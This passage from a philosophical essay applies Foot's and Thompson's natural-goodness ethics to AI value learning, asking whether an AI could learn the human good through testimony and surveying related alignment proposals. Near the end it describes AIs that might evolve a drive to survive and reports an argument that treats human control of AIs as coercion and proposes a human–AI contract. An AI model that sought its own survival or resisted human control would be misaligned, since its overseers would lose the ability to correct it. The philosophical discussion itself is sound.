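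If McDowell and Hursthouse are right that people can assess moral claims only from inside an ethical outlook, an AI would have to start from judgments people already make, such as that children owe their parents gratitude and that a daughter's life is her own. It might then find that a society praises filial duty in everyone but leaves daughters to nurse their parents, because of false beliefs about what women are naturally suited to. It could also tell people what years of nursing do to a carer's health. But it would be using some human moral opinions to correct others, when the hope was that it could learn about the human good without relying on any.

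A Western slant would do the most damage here, because if knowledge of the human form begins from an outlook, the starting point may affect where the inquiry ends. Further observation could remove the slant if the form were known by observation. One AI might start from Confucius and another from the kind of advice that Jeripity Venkata recorded. Both could revise their beliefs with equal care and still disagree about whether the daughter may take a job abroad.

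It may still be that only those who have the human form can know it from within. If a machine used Thompson's phrase "the life form I bear", the phrase would refer to nothing, because a machine bears no life form. His view that thought belongs to living things even seems to imply that a machine has no thoughts. Functionalists reject this, because they define a mental state by the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes the functionalist side and argues that we can ascribe beliefs to present models. Even before that dispute is settled, an AI that can't know the human form from within can ask people who do.

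### Is it enough to ask?

People learn most of what they know from others. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, and an AI can know that human hunger usually stops after a meal, because many people have said so and have no reason to lie. An AI should be able to learn a large part of morality the same way. For example, nearly everyone who has been betrayed by a friend reports that it is bad, and an AI has strong reason to believe them.

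The case of the frail parent is different because the witnesses disagree. When weather forecasters disagree, we can check whose forecasts came true, but no such record exists for claims about filial duty. The AI could discount some witnesses on other grounds. A son who stands to inherit the house is a poor judge of whether his mother needs expensive care, and a writer who never spoke to any carers knows less than one who was a carer for ten years. The AI could also look for people whose views are missing, such as the old women themselves. Thoughtful, well-informed people would still remain on both sides, and to decide which of them is wise, the AI would need some of the knowledge it was hoping to get from them.

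It also has to deal with cases that no witness has considered. Suppose a father with advanced dementia is cheerful around a machine he mistakes for his son. Does the son still have a duty to visit? Knowing only a list of verdicts isn't enough to answer this, but understanding why people visit their parents may be.

An AI could gain some of this understanding through interpretation, by looking for a set of reasons that makes sense of most reports together instead of accepting them one at a time. But the linguist in Thompson's comparison can tell whether what her informants say is true only "if it happens that she knows about the matter under discussion". She can learn what they mean by "it snowed yesterday" and still not know whether it did. An AI could likewise learn exactly what people mean by "an ungrateful son" without knowing whether the man who stops visiting is one.

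One could object that this treats the AI too much as a stranger. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has taken in people's arguments, excuses and regrets, and its training is in some ways like an upbringing. If an AI came to treat a debt as a reason to pay, as Lott's just woman does, it is hard to see why Lott should deny that it shares her knowledge of the human form merely because it was never born. This objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that only human beings could know such things. But an AI that learned this way would be one more participant in human moral argument, with no independent evidence to settle it.

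Through testimony and interpretation together, an AI would probably learn the large part of morality on which experienced people agree, and understand well why they disagree about the rest. A wise human knows about as much. Foot and Anscombe couldn't settle their disagreement about euthanasia, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an AI settle it before we credit it with any moral knowledge.

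### Proposals that resemble this one

Several writers have suggested that AI developers look to something firmer than people's current preferences. Of these proposals, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* relies most heavily on biology. Value learning means building an AI that finds out what people value and then acts on it. The essay proposes that the AI should look for the preferences evolution has given us, including our liking for parks and honesty, and for the compromises that allow us to live in groups. It compares an AI to a beaver's dam, a tool that exists for its makers' benefit.

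The essay sets aside whether these preferences are right, which is the question Foot's theory is about. The difference matters when people want things that harm them, as many do with sugar. The essay concedes that evolutionary psychology can't settle whether an AI should respect the craving or the person's health, so it relies instead on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One reader commented that values taken from this source would favour one's own tribe. The essay answers that human fairness covers every member of a society, and that trade has now made humanity a single society. This answer won't persuade anyone who thinks foreigners aren't members of their society.

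Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that evolutionary debunking arguments make it hard even to state what an AI should be aligned with. These arguments start from the idea that people have many of their moral beliefs because such beliefs helped their ancestors to reproduce, and that the beliefs might have helped even if they were false. If Dale and Saad are right, tracing a value to our evolutionary past gives us no reason to trust it and may give us a reason to doubt it.

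In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They include health, meaning, character and close relationships in flourishing, a list Foot or Nussbaum would recognize. But they insist that individuals and communities should decide which conception of a good life a system serves, to avoid paternalism. On Foot's view, a community can be mistaken about the human good. She could still accept their rule as a matter of politics, because even if there is a true answer, it doesn't follow that a company should impose it on a billion users.

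Kazeev and Phan are more willing to overrule people. They argue that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and loyalty to the tribe, so human nature is part of the problem. They would train AI systems to be competent within three fixed limits: factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Their defence of the rule of law resembles Anscombe's argument about promising, since they say people can't cooperate on a large scale without predictable rules. They base their limits on what people would want from an AI when they think about it calmly, rather than on the human form.

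In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Grietzer rejects the idea that a good agent picks a goal and then looks for the best means to it. A mathematician tries to do mathematics well, and good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. Grietzer thinks kindness works similarly, since caring about kindness involves promoting it kindly. Grietzer compares this to a tiger's health, which helps to keep the tiger healthy five minutes later. The comparison resembles the organisational account of function. But Grietzer uses "natural" for patterns that are stable, easy to learn and likely to arise in different kinds of rational creature, possibly including AIs, whereas Thompson ties human virtue to one particular life form.

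None of these proposals defends the natural goodness version outright. Some adherents of the natural-law tradition, which goes back to Aquinas, come closer. They argue that an AI should be guided by human flourishing, which they think biology, psychology and history can help us discover. They base this on a general theory of the natures of things, but they have yet to explain how a fact about a heart's function leads to a duty for a reasoning agent. No one seems to have given the full argument from Thompson's natural-historical judgments to a machine's values and defended it against Woodcock.

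### Would human standards apply to the AI?

On Foot's theory, even if an AI learned that justice is a virtue in human beings, injustice would not be a defect in the AI. A standard applies to an individual because of the kind it belongs to, and the AI isn't human. Similarly, the standards for oaks don't apply to a forester who knows what oaks need and fells them anyway.

The theory seems to class an AI with artifacts such as vacuum cleaners, whose goodness depends on their users' interests. Facts about the human form would then matter to its design, because they are facts about what is good for its users. An AI that encouraged a lonely man to give up his friends would be a bad product, and if its makers knew and did nothing, they would be acting badly by the ordinary standard for human wills.

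This answer may no longer hold if AIs come to have a good of their own. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* warns against breeding AIs that compete and evolve, because they would develop their own interests and a drive to survive. Such AIs might have a life form in something like Thompson's sense. If they did, their virtues would be whatever suited that form, and might not include justice towards human beings, as the virtues of Thompson's Martians might not.

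Someone who thinks moral standards apply to every reasoning creature can be more hopeful. Sekatskaya describes one possibility, "natural alignment", in which an AI comes to share our values by discovering the same moral truths. She doubts this would work while people keep AIs under forced control, and proposes a contract between humans and AIs instead. Crane and Sandler also think an artificial agent could be subject to moral standards without belonging to any biological kind. Foot's followers can't adopt this view unless they give up the claim that the human form alone sets the standard for human reasoning.

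Anscombe's argument about promising also bears on how people should build AIs. As people come to depend on machines for things they used to ask of one another, they need to rely on what the machines tell them. That gives people a good reason to build AIs that do what they say they will do, though an AI that broke its word would be faulty in the way a clock is when it tells the wrong time.
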